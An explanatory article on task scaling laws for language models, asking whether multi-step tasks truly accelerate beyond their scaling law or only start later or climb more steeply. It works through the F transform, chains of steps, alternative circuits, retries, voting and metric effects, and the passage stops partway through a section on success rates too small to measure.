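# Super-scaling in task performance: whether multi-step tasks outgrow their scaling law or only climb more steeply

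## What it means to grow faster than a scaling law

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generally succeed at more tasks as their developers make them larger. Researchers measure a model's scale by its number of parameters (N), the values that training adjusts, or by the computation used to train it (C). On many tasks, the success rate (P), the probability that a model completes the task in one attempt, rises with scale along a smooth curve called a task scaling law. Super-scaling is growth faster than that curve. The question of whether super-scaling happens comes up most often for multi-step tasks, which a model completes only if it gets every step right.

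Suppose a family of six models attempts a problem that takes ten steps. The smallest model has 1 billion parameters, and each of the others is four times the size of the one before. The models succeed on any single step 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98% of the time, so the gains shrink as the models grow. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the same models solve the whole problem 0.1%, 3%, 18%, 42%, 65% and 81% of the time. On a test of a hundred such problems, the smallest model would most likely score zero, and a plot of the results would look flat and then climb steeply. All twelve figures come from one formula with a fixed rate of improvement, even though the results look as if something sped up.

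Real curves of this shape started a long debate. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of them and called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Textbook accounts such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describe the onset as sudden, while noting the objection that the suddenness comes from the choice of metric. The invented family above meets the 2022 definition without any acceleration, so testing for acceleration also requires a baseline.

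### From loss to success rate

The baseline starts with the quantity that training reduces. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a body of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.076, so that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. The trend held over more than six orders of magnitude. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, then fitted images, video and mathematics problems with a power law plus a constant, which is the form now usually called the loss scaling law:

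L = cN^-α + L0

The constant L0 is the irreducible loss, which comes from randomness in the data that no model could predict. The other term is the reducible loss. Its coefficient c sets its initial size, and its exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks with scale. The reducible loss falls in a straight line when plotted against N with both axes logarithmic.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this law as a local empirical model, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law breaks down for very large models, whose loss falls more slowly than a power law predicts. It splits the loss into three parts and finds, across 32 models, that only one part follows a power law. The improvement in fit is modest, though (on Wikipedia text, an R² of 0.863 against 0.842 for the undivided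 loss), and a positive L0 would also make the total loss fall more slowly than a pure power law. Henighan and colleagues could not yet get a meaningful estimate of L0 for natural language. The reported departures are towards slower improvement, so they give no reason to expect performance on tasks to improve faster.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities*, carry the law over from loss to tasks. Say the correct answer to a question is a particular string of tokens. The probability that the model writes that string is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Each of these probabilities equals exp(-loss) for that token. If the loss on the i-th token follows the scaling law with its own c_i, α_i and L0_i, then

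P = product over i of exp(-c_i N^-α_i - L0_i)

Multiplying exponentials adds up what is inside them. Set every L0_i to zero, give all the tokens the same exponent α, write c for the sum of the c_i, and the product collapses into the task scaling law:

P = exp(-c N^-α)

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) derives the same formula more crudely. It assumes that every token is equally hard and independent of the others, and acknowledges in a footnote that the independence assumption is false. Hu and colleagues do not need that assumption, because the product of the tokens' conditional probabilities is exactly the probability of the whole answer. They do assume that the scaling law, which describes an average over a large body of text, holds for the individual tokens of one answer, and they make three further assumptions.

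They assume that one way of writing the correct answer is so much likelier than the rest that the rest can be ignored. This is often false. As they point out, a programming problem usually has several valid solutions, and even the string "123" can be written in three different ways with GPT-4's tokens. If two answers are equally likely and each follows the law, counting both doubles P, which lowers -log P by log 2. That fixed amount becomes a larger share of -log P as -log P shrinks, so the combined success rate improves slightly faster than the law predicts. A slight acceleration could therefore come just from adding the two probabilities, though it could not last long, since they cannot add up to more than 1.

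If the irreducible loss is zero, a good enough model would always succeed. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) defends this assumption for benchmarks because accuracy cannot exceed 1, but allows for a lower ceiling where a benchmark contains mislabelled or ambiguous questions. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the irreducible loss from data, using Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With one attempt per problem, the fitted value was about 2, which would cap the success rate at exp(-2), or 13.5%, however much computation went into training. With about a hundred attempts per problem, the fitted value fell to roughly zero.

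That 2 more likely reflects how far the Pythia recipe could get, or how a fit behaves when its largest model still fails most of the time, than a property of the problems. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a score of 96.4% on GSM8K for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model. Whatever its origin, a leftover constant makes success level off early, so it can hide an acceleration but not produce one.

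The remaining assumption, that all tokens share one exponent, has a little indirect support. Henighan and colleagues found that the loss on individual images falls with model size in the same way as the average over all images, and they expected other kinds of data to behave similarly. But their result is for whole images, not tokens within an answer, and Hu and colleagues saw different test questions improve at different rates. If exponents differ within one answer, the sum inside the exponential is no longer a single power law, and the term that falls most slowly eventually dominates it.

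Despite all these idealisations, the formula works rather well in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses a similar one, in which the average of -log(pass rate) is a power law in computation. OpenAI used it to predict GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, tested the law in computation on twelve benchmarks, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted it to the smaller training runs and extrapolated to runs up to 6.7 times larger. Their predictions of accuracy were off by 2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.5 for a more flexible curve with a built-in break.

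Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their results support the law where models already succeed some of the time, but provide little evidence about scores near zero, where the supposed break occurs.

The exponent depends on whether it is measured against model size, N, or computation, C. When developers train every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, as Hu and colleagues did, C grows with the square of N, so the exponent in C is half the exponent in N. A curve that is straight against log N is then also straight against log C, so the choice of variable does not affect whether the curve bends.

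### F and the three kinds of growth

Taking the logarithm of the task scaling law twice turns it into a straight line. The first logarithm gives -log P = cN^-α. The second gives the quantity that Hu and colleagues call F:

F = log(-log P) = log c - α log N

F falls as success improves, which takes some getting used to. A success rate of 1% corresponds to F = 1.53, a rate of 37% to F = 0, and a rate of 90% to F = -2.25. Plotted against log N, a task that obeys the law gives a line with slope -α, and Hu and colleagues classify tasks by how they depart from it:

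- If F is linear in log N, the task shows scaling law growth.
- If F is convex, so that its descent flattens out, the task shows sub-scaling law growth. Each further multiplication of scale buys less than the law would give.
- If F is concave, so that it bends downward ever more steeply, the task shows super-scaling law growth.

Hu and colleagues use the term "super-scaling law growth" in the first version of their paper, where they also offer it as a mathematical definition of a task that requires emergent abilities. In a later version they call the concave case "accelerated emergence". Both terms are narrower than Wei and colleagues' idea of emergence, because an ability can be absent in small models and present in large ones under all three kinds of growth. Hu and colleagues remark that all three look like exponential growth at the point where success first becomes noticeable.

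The definition applies to tasks on which a model with no ability scores zero. On a multiple-choice test, random guessing gets some answers right, so P does not approach zero however small the model is. Krajewski and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the chance score and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1.

### Three meanings of "faster"

People who say that multi-step tasks improve faster with scale can mean at least three different things, and only one of them is super-scaling.

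A task that seems to grow faster may only be starting later. In the invented family, the single step and the ten-step problem have the same exponent, 0.5, but the coefficient c is ten times larger for the ten-step problem because ten equal terms add up inside the exponential. A larger c shifts the whole curve to the right along the log N axis without changing its shape. With an exponent of 0.5, a tenfold increase in c means a hundredfold shift in model size, so the models pass 50% on the single step at 1 billion parameters and on the full problem at 100 billion. Between 1 billion and 1,024 billion parameters, the single step gains 48 percentage points and the full problem gains 80, but only because that range covers the steep part of the full problem's curve and the tail of the single step's.

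The line may instead be steeper, meaning that α is larger and the task responds faster to scale. Going from 1% to 90% success divides -log P by about 44, which requires a model larger by a factor of 44 raised to the power 1/α. That factor is about 1,900 at an exponent of 0.5 and 44 at an exponent of 1. The coefficient does not affect it. Exponents also depend on what counts as success. In the Pythia fits, the exponent in computation rose from about 0.12 with a single attempt per problem to about 0.38 with a great many, for the same models and problems. A steeper line is still straight, so measurements on small models are enough to extend it.

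In the third case the exponent rises with scale, and F bends. Suppose that in the invented family each fourfold increase in size divided -log P first by 2, then by 3, then by 4, where the law divides it by 2 every time. The first four models would solve the ten-step problem 0.1%, 3%, 32% and 75% of the time, compared with 0.1%, 3%, 18% and 42% under the law. A forecast based on only the two smallest models would put the fourth at 42%, which is 33 percentage points too low. This is why Hu and colleagues single out the concave case as the hard one to predict and worry that such a task "might go out of control" in larger models.

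A steeper law and a bend are easy to confuse when there are few data points. If every fourfold increase in model size divides the negative log of the success rate by 2.9, three such increases raise the success rate from 0.1% to 75%, just as the bending curve does. The two differ only in between, where the steeper law gives 9% and 43% and the bending curve gives 3% and 32%. It is therefore impossible to distinguish them with two model sizes, and three are enough only if the measurements are good.

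### The same curve on different axes

Much of the disagreement over sudden jumps arises because a curve can accelerate on one set of axes and slow down on another. The table gives the shape of the task scaling law on four common plots, with c and α fixed. The last column shows the gains between successive models on the invented ten-step problem, where α is 0.5.

| Plot | Shape of P = exp(-cN^-α) | Successive gains, ten-step problem |
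|---|---|---|
| P against N | Accelerates while P is below exp(-1 - 1/α), here 0.05, then decelerates | 1.0, 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.02 percentage points per extra billion parameters |
| P against log N | Accelerates while P is below 1/e (about 0.37), then decelerates | 3, 15, 24, 23, 16 percentage points per fourfold increase |
| log P against log N | Decelerates throughout | 3.5, 1.7, 0.87, 0.43, 0.22 per fourfold increase |
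| F against log N | Straight | -0.69 per fourfold increase, every time |

The threshold of 1/e comes from differentiating the law twice. Let u = -log P. The slope of P against log N is then α·u·exp(-u), and the derivative of that slope with respect to log N has the same sign as u - 1. The curve gets steeper as long as u exceeds 1, which means P is below 1/e. Any task that obeys the law exactly will therefore seem to accelerate on the most common kind of plot, success rate against the logarithm of scale, until models solve a little over a third of the problems.

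Krajewski and colleagues found this shape in real data, where accuracy on benchmarks such as HellaSwag first curved upward with computation and then levelled off. They rejected fitting a power law to accuracy itself because such a curve can only bend one way. A power law fitted to -log(accuracy) gives both bends with two fitted numbers.

On the third plot, the same law looks like a slowdown. The slope of log P against log N is α times -log P, so it shrinks steadily as models improve, and at any given size it is ten times larger for the ten-step problem than for the single step. If we fit a straight line to this plot or the second one, its log-linear slope depends heavily on which models we include. Comparing these slopes between an easy task and a hard one is little help in determining whether either task departs from its law.

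Berti and colleagues complain that critics of emergence made jumps disappear by switching to a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up as much room as one from 0.1% to 1%. They are right that the switch can hide a jump that matters to anyone using the model. But the linear axis is no more neutral, because it makes even a task with a constant exponent appear to outgrow its scaling law. To judge whether a task does outgrow its law, we should use axes on which the law is a straight line.

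One of their own examples, which they call striking, shows the difference this makes. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. These scores correspond to F values of 1.53, 0.93 and -1.50. The exponent is 0.78 between the first two models and 0.93 between the last two. A straight line through the two smaller models predicts a score of 72% for the largest, so the task scaling law accounts for nearly all of the jump. The results still bend slightly toward super-scaling, but this depends on a score rounded to the nearest percent. The smallest model's true score could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the first exponent anywhere from 0.66 to 0.96.

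## What theory predicts for chains of steps and for alternative routes

The simplest account of a multi-step task assumes that its k steps are equally hard, that they succeed or fail independently, and that the task succeeds only if every step does. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a single model's probability of success as (1 - ε)^k, where ε is the probability that each step fails. This is never more than exp(-εk), so the model's success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. The same assumptions predict a less dramatic result for a task of fixed length as models grow.

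### Equal steps

Suppose each step follows the task scaling law, with a success rate of exp(-cN^-α). Multiplying k of these together gives

P = exp(-kcN^-α)

and taking the logarithm twice gives

F = log k + log c - α log N

Chaining k steps moves the line up by log k without changing its slope, as in the invented family of six models. A model needs k^(1/α) times as many parameters to reach a given success rate on the chain as to reach the same rate on one step.

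If the exponent is 0.3 and a model with 1 billion parameters gets a single step right 90% of the time, models with 10 and 100 billion parameters get it right 95% and 97% of the time. Success on ten steps rises from 35% to 59% and then 77% across the same three sizes. From the smallest model to the largest, the ten-step task gains 42 percentage points and the single step gains 7. At every size, log P climbs ten times as steeply for the ten-step task.

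Again, this compares a task in the middle of its curve with one near the top. At matched accuracy the difference disappears, because the slope of P against the logarithm of N is

dP/d(ln N) = αP(-ln P)

and k does not appear in it. With ten steps and an exponent of 0.3, the shift in size is a factor of about 2,150. If the law held that far down, a model with some 460,000 parameters would get the single step right 35% of the time, and models ten and a hundred times larger would reach 59% and 77%, exactly as on the ten-step task. The slope is never more than α/e, so at an exponent of 0.3 no task of any length can gain more than about 25 percentage points from a tenfold increase in size. The long task rises later, and no faster.

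*Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, seems to contradict this. In its example, as the chance of heads on one coin increases, the chance P that all k coins come up heads increases much more sharply. The post plots this curve against the single coin's probability and against the logarithm of that probability, which is minus the loss. Against the logarithm, the slope of P is kP, so a ten-step task does climb ten times as steeply as a single step at the same accuracy.

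Both results are right because their horizontal axes differ. At a given success rate, the ten-step task has a tenth of the loss per step. Under a power law, a tenfold increase in size removes a fixed fraction of the remaining loss (half of it, when the exponent is 0.3). The absolute change in loss is therefore ten times smaller where the curve is ten times steeper, and the two factors cancel when the axis is log N. The coin plot shows how much a small improvement per step raises the success rate, but it does not show that long tasks respond faster to scale.

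Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, applied the chain argument to models that always output their most likely token. For these models, the correct token's rank matters more than its probability. Using 24 models from four families, they measured how often the correct token was among a model's top k predictions. Minus the logarithm of that frequency fell as a power of model size, with an R² of around 0.99 for k up to about 100. If every token in a run must rank in the top k, and positions are independent and equally hard, then minus the logarithm of the probability that they all do is proportional to the length of the run. They call length an "amplifier" that sharpens a smooth token-level law into a rise that looks sudden.

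Length amplifies -log P, but the calculation above shows that this delays the rise without making it sharper on a logarithmic size axis. Their own exponents for the top-ranked token also make a sudden rise hard to obtain, since they run from about 0.05 to 0.13 across their datasets and model families. Even at 0.13, going from 1% to 90% would take a model more than a trillion times larger, whatever the answer's length. On three-digit addition, by contrast, the GPT-3 scores imply an exponent of 0.8 or more. So a law for the average token cannot account for the jumps that started the debate. Either the tokens that decide such tasks improve much faster than average, or something other than length speeds up improvement on these tasks.

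Several things could explain why a model learns a task late. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) points out that a change in the coefficient, the exponent or the irreducible loss can alter the order in which power-law curves cross a threshold. It adds that a model may not learn a composite task until it has learned one of the component skills.

### A baseline on which longer tasks are steeper

Under a simpler baseline, multi-step tasks do have steeper log-linear slopes, meaning slopes of log P against log N. Suppose that a step's success rate is a power of size, P = aN^b, so that log P rises in a straight line against log N. Then k independent steps give a^k N^(kb), another straight line, with slope kb. If a step succeeds 10%, 20% and 40% of the time at three sizes a factor of ten apart, a task of three such steps succeeds 0.1%, 0.8% and 6.4% of the time. Each tenfold increase in size doubles the step's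 success rate and multiplies the task's by eight.

The baseline can only be temporary, since P would eventually exceed 1. It also conflicts with the task scaling law, under which log P flattens continually as models improve. If log P kept rising in a straight line up to a size N0, then -log P would equal b(log N0 - log N), and F would be

F = log b + log(log N0 - log N)

which bends downward. By the definition of Hu and colleagues, a task that followed this baseline would show super-scaling even with a single step. Adding steps replaces b with kb and so moves F up by log k, just as before. The greater slope of log P against log N is real, but it is not evidence that longer tasks depart further from the task scaling law.

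### Steps that improve at different rates

Real steps need not share an exponent. A chain might combine reading a table, which improves quickly with scale, and keeping track of a sign, which improves slowly. Hu and colleagues proved that such a chain shows sub-scaling. Let u_i = c_i N^-α_i be the contribution of step i to -log P, so that F is the logarithm of the sum of the u_i. Differentiating F twice with respect to log N gives

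F'' = [ (Σ α_i² u_i)(Σ u_i) - (Σ α_i u_i)² ] / (Σ u_i)²

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, (Σ a_i b_i)² is at most (Σ a_i²)(Σ b_i²) for any two lists of numbers. Setting a_i = α_i √u_i and b_i = √u_i shows that the numerator cannot be negative. F is therefore convex, and straight only if all the exponents are equal.

The local exponent is the downward slope of F at a given model size. For a chain, it is the average of the steps' exponents, each weighted by its share of -log P, and F'' is the variance of those exponents under the same weights. As models grow, the steps that improve quickly stop contributing failures, so the weight shifts to the step that improves most slowly and the local exponent falls towards that step's exponent.

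Suppose a chain has two steps, with exponents of 0.6 and 0.2, and at 1 billion parameters the fast step contributes 3 to -log P and the slow one 0.5. The chain then succeeds 3% of the time, and successive tenfold increases in size raise that to 34%, 68% and 84%. A straight line through the first two values of F predicts 72% and 91% for the last two sizes. Hu and colleagues explain the theorem by saying that easy steps drive the early growth and the most difficult ones eventually limit it. "Difficult" has to mean slow to improve, because in this example the fast step causes most of the early failures.

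Wei and colleagues, among others, had suggested that multi-step reasoning could cause emergence, and Hu and colleagues use the theorem to reject it as a cause of accelerated emergence. The result is more general than they state, because the same differentiation works for independent steps that do not follow the law. The chain's F'' then equals the weighted average of the steps' own second derivatives plus the weighted variance of their slopes. Because this variance is never negative, requiring every step to succeed can only push F towards sub-scaling. If a chain of independent steps accelerates, at least one of its steps must be accelerating too.

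A skill that switches on at some threshold would be such a step. In the quanta model, which *Position* (2025) summarises, a network either has a skill or lacks it, depending on its size, data and training time. If the frequencies of skills in the data follow a power law, the many separate switches add up to a smooth scaling law for the loss. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) solves a related model in which each skill switches on along an S-shaped curve during training, and a network of limited size has room only for the most frequent skills. The average loss can therefore be smooth even if there are abrupt steps, although the derivation of the task scaling law assumed that each token follows the smooth curve.

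Suppose one of the ten steps in the worked example is replaced with one that succeeds 1% of the time up to 10 billion parameters and 95% of the time from 100 billion. The chain then succeeds 0.4%, 0.6%, 75% and 84% of the time at 1 billion, 10 billion, 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The average exponent over the three intervals is 0.04, then 1.24, then 0.23. Results from the two smaller models show almost no sign of the jump that follows. F bends sharply downward and then flattens again, which Hu and colleagues would call mixed growth. A longer task draws on more skills, so it is more likely to include one that switches on only at large scale, but testing that skill alone would also show the jump.

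### Several ways to succeed

If a task needs several independent steps to succeed and each step follows the task scaling law, F can only bend upward or stay straight. Having several ways to succeed has the opposite effect. Hu and colleagues suppose that a network contains several circuits, meaning groups of components that each carry out one computation, and that any of them can solve the task. They took the idea from research on grokking, in which a network trained for long enough passes from memorising its training examples to solving new ones. If each circuit follows the task scaling law and the task's success rate is that of the best circuit, then

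F = log(-log max P_i) = min over i of (log c_i - α_i log N)

The maximum becomes a minimum because F falls as P rises. Each term is a straight line in log N, so F, as the minimum of these lines, is concave. Wherever the lowest line changes, the new one must fall more steeply. The task therefore shows super-scaling if one circuit's line replaces another's as the lowest and the two circuits have different exponents.

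Suppose that one circuit has an exponent of 0.1 and succeeds 5% of the time at 1 billion parameters, while another has an exponent of 0.6 and almost never succeeds at that size. Over the next three tenfold increases in size, the first circuit reaches 9%, 15% and 22%, and the second 5%, 47% and 83%. Using the better circuit at each size gives success rates of 5%, 9%, 47% and 83%. A forecast from the two smallest models would put the third at 15%. Hu and colleagues draw the safety lesson that a stronger, still unknown circuit may overtake the one described by a curve fitted to small models. The acceleration is limited, however, because F is straight again once the second circuit leads, and the local exponent can never exceed that of the fastest circuit.

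Hu and colleagues call this combination "majority voting", but their formula takes a maximum, and the two behave differently. If the 83% circuit voted with two independent circuits that each succeed 22% of the time, a majority would be right only 34% of the time. The theorem needs some mechanism that lets the best circuit determine the answer. (The curve that they fit to real data is a softer, weighted mixture of two circuits.)

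*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) analyses the same contrast for repeated answers from one model. With only two possible answers, adding votes pushes the success rate towards 100% if a single answer is right more than half the time, and towards 0% if it is right less often than that. On a test split evenly between the two kinds of problem, the success rate under voting levels off at 50%. With a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer, the success rate approaches 100%.

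### Retries and checks

A perfect checker has its own effect on the scaling curve. If a model makes m independent attempts and the checker recognises any correct one, the task fails only when all m attempts fail:

P' = 1 - (1 - P)^m

When P is tiny, P' is approximately mP, so -log P' is smaller than -log P by about log m. That difference becomes negligible relative to -log P as P approaches zero, so the local exponent is close to α. When P is near 1, write q for the small failure rate 1 - P. Under the law, q is approximately cN^-α. The failure rate after m attempts is q^m, or approximately c^m N^(-mα), so the local exponent approaches mα. Between these limits the exponent rises from α towards mα, and F is concave. Success within m attempts therefore meets the definition of super-scaling, even though a single attempt follows the task scaling law exactly.

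If the exponent is 0.3 and the smallest model succeeds on 1% of single attempts, successive tenfold increases in size raise that rate to 10%, 31%, 56% and 75%. With four attempts, the five models score 4%, 34%, 78%, 96% and 99.6%, and the average exponents over the four intervals are 0.48, 0.63, 0.82 and 0.97, rising toward 1.2. Even the first is well above 0.3, and the exponent comes within 10% of 0.3 only when the single-attempt success rate P is below about one in four million.

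Similarly, Yue and colleagues found larger exponents when the correct token could appear anywhere in a model's top hundred predictions than when it had to come first, in nearly every model family and dataset they tested. The curve tends to steepen when the criterion for success is more forgiving, but not when the task is longer.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use the retry formula to explain why longer reasoning can make abilities appear in smaller models. They treat a chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers, as a series of tries at a required skill. If each try succeeds with probability r, then t tries multiply the slope of success against model size by t(1 - r)^(t-1). At r = 1%, the slope grows until there are 99 tries, when it is 37 times steeper. At r = 50% or above, extra tries make it shallower. However, this limit depends on using linear axes. At r = 75%, four tries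 cut the slope to a sixteenth, because success has little room to improve, but roughly triple the local exponent.

Their model also covers whole chains, in which the reasoner must complete k skills in order within T tries. A failed try uses up one of the T tries but doesn't undo any progress. If T equals k, the probability of success is r^k. With s spare tries, the chain fails only after at least s + 1 errors, so for reliable models the local exponent approaches (s + 1)α. The table applies several schemes to the ten-step example, where each step has an exponent of 0.3. All of the schemes assume that the system detects its failures.

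| Ten-step task | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | Average exponent, first and second interval | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no recovery | 35% | 59% | 77% | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Two attempts at the whole chain | 58% | 83% | 95% | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.6 |
| Up to two attempts at each step | 90% | 97% | 99.3% | 0.58, 0.59 | 0.6 |
| Two spare tries for use anywhere | 89% | 98% | 99.7% | 0.74, 0.82 | 0.9 |

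Checking and retrying each step helps much more than doing so only for the finished chain, because a late error does not throw away the earlier work. When the individual steps are already reliable, two attempts per step make the line nearly twice as steep but still almost straight, so super-scaling in the strict sense would look like a steeper law. A practical limit is that longer chains get fewer retries per step if a fixed number has to cover the whole chain (*Grounded Scaling*, 2026).

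A perfect checker is often unavailable, but voting can partly replace it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a model answer each step repeatedly until one answer led every other by K votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the step succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 - p)/p)^K)

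For p near 1, the remaining failure rate is about (1 - p)^K, so the local exponent is about Kα. For p below one half, voting increases the failure rate.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the scheme on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave the model, GPT-4.1 mini, the strategy and the current position, and asked for one move at a time. At an error rate of one in a thousand, an uncorrected run would have practically no chance of finishing. The formula predicts that, at that rate, a run would have a 35% chance of finishing with a lead of two votes and a 99.9% chance with a lead of three. With a lead of three, the system made every move correctly, which shows that error correction can overcome the exponential decay with length. They made the full run with only one model, so the larger exponent remains a prediction of the formula.

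### When the assumptions fail

Voting works only if a model does not keep making the same mistake. In two runs over 10,000 randomly chosen moves, Meyerson and colleagues found no move that went wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, more moves failed on both of the first two votes than chance would predict, and one move needed 18 rounds. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted removed some of these repeated errors.

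Whether to assume that a model can recover from an error also depends on the task. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) points out that an arithmetic error in a written solution usually contradicts information still present in the question, so a capable model can recompute the quantity and continue. When a task needs more serial steps than a model can do internally, the model has to do the computation in the written chain. On such tasks, models with up to 14 billion parameters almost never silently repaired an altered step, and the larger ones followed the altered text more consistently. For strictly serial work, then, multiplying the steps' success probabilities may be a fair model even when the reasoner has room for extra steps. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues consider an extreme version in which one early failure reduces all later chances of success to zero, so extra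 steps achieve nothing, though fresh attempts still help.

Papers disagree about how chains perform when their steps are not independent. *Grounded Scaling* concludes that chains succeed more often than the product of their steps' success rates if failures cluster, because a good session then gets through many steps. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) derives the opposite, a decay faster than exponential when errors are positively correlated. The two-step case shows that positive correlation helps, because the probability that both steps succeed equals the product of their separate success rates plus the covariance of their failures. If two steps each fail 10% of the time and always fail together, both succeed 90% of the time, compared with 81% under independence. Long chains can still do worse than a simple estimate suggests for other reasons, such as an error rate that grows as the context fills up.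 *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) reports that 20-step chains succeed far more often than the product predicts, but this is partly because of how it grades them, and the result does not settle the general question.

Correlation also affects the shape of the curve. Suppose that problems differ in difficulty, and that a hard problem makes all of its steps hard. On each problem the steps are independent and follow the task scaling law, but the coefficient varies from problem to problem. If it follows an exponential distribution with mean c, averaging over problems gives

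P = 1 / (1 + kcN^-α)

The local exponent of this curve starts near zero and rises to α. With the values of the worked example, a single step has an exponent of 0.29 between 1 and 10 billion parameters, close to the true 0.3. The ten-step task has exponents of 0.23 and then 0.26 over the two tenfold intervals, and a hundred-step task has 0.12 and then 0.15. Longer tasks therefore have shallower lines on the F plot, and these lines bend towards super-scaling over sizes at which the single step's line looks straight. This bend appears even though every step on every problem still follows its scaling law.

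This averaged curve, called a log-sigmoid, can be very hard to distinguish from the task scaling law in practice. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed team, fits both forms to the average progress of AI agents over 134 long tasks, using hours of work in place of model size. With an adjustable ceiling on each curve, the log-sigmoid's error was 0.390 points on a 100-point scale, and the error of the task scaling law's form was 0.402. Only one of the two curves accelerates under the definition of Hu and colleagues.

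## How measurement can create or hide an acceleration

When two curves fit almost equally well, as they did on EdgeBench, the way researchers score, sample and average a test can determine which way F bends. Some of these choices make models that follow the task scaling law appear to outgrow it, and others hide a real acceleration. All-or-nothing scoring, the most famous of these choices, has neither effect.

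### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many sudden jumps in performance come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p. If only an exact match counts, the score on an answer of L tokens is about p^L. Token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or change to correct the answer, is about L(1 - p). If p rises from 50% to 90%, exact matches on five-token answers rise from 3% to 59%, while the edit distance falls from 2.5 tokens to 0.5.

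One test of whether measurement can create an acceleration used four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump as the models got larger, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by edit distance.

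Switching between these metrics does not change the shape of F, because requiring L correct tokens only adds log L to it, as with equal steps in a chain. Replacing exact match with partial credit can make a jump disappear from a plot, but the choice of metric neither creates nor removes super-scaling. The experiment also gives some support to the equal-steps model, because accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. But the match is only qualitative, as Berti and colleagues point out, and a bend between the two largest models is unlikely to be visible in the data because they are 26-fold apart.

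The same paper also covers BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. In an earlier set of hand labels, two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The multiple-choice grade gives full marks if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. For Google's LaMDA models, replacing that grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, made the jumps disappear.

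Schaeffer and colleagues also screened for jumps with an "emergence score", the range of a model family's results divided by the median change between neighbouring sizes. Berti and colleagues object that the cutoff of 100 is too strict, since four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5. The objection is reasonable, because if those models are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, F falls by 0.26, 0.36 and then 2.73, which is a sharp acceleration. But lowering the cutoff would not help much, because the score does not depend on how far apart the models are. A task that obeyed the law exactly with an exponent of 1, and on which the largest of the four GPT-3 models succeeded 80% of the time, would score about 270.

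Defenders of emergence reply that exact success is what matters. Windows on Theory compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply, and an athlete who almost clears it still falls. Reasoning is often similar, since one wrong step can ruin everything after it. Partial credit can also reward answers that are far off. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and Berti and colleagues note that an answer of 2724 is a single edit away but wrong by 7,000. Wei and colleagues considered exact match the only sensible metric for tasks such as unscrambling words.

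This is a good defence of exact match as a measure of usefulness, but it does not show that exact match outgrows its law. A stronger objection to the mirage argument is that some jumps remain under metrics that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues found three BIG-Bench tasks that jumped under every available metric, including BLEU and ROUGE, which reward overlap with a reference text. However, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that these two metrics are also sharp. BLEU multiplies the match rates for runs of one to four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it has no four-word run.

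Windows on Theory adds that we may not know how to break a task into smoothly improving parts until we can solve it. Plotting F for the whole task avoids this problem, as long as the test can detect small models' rare successes.

### Success rates too small to see

On a test of 100 questions, a model with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99% chance of scoring zero. F is then undefined, and how the analyst handles the zero can determine which way the curve bends.

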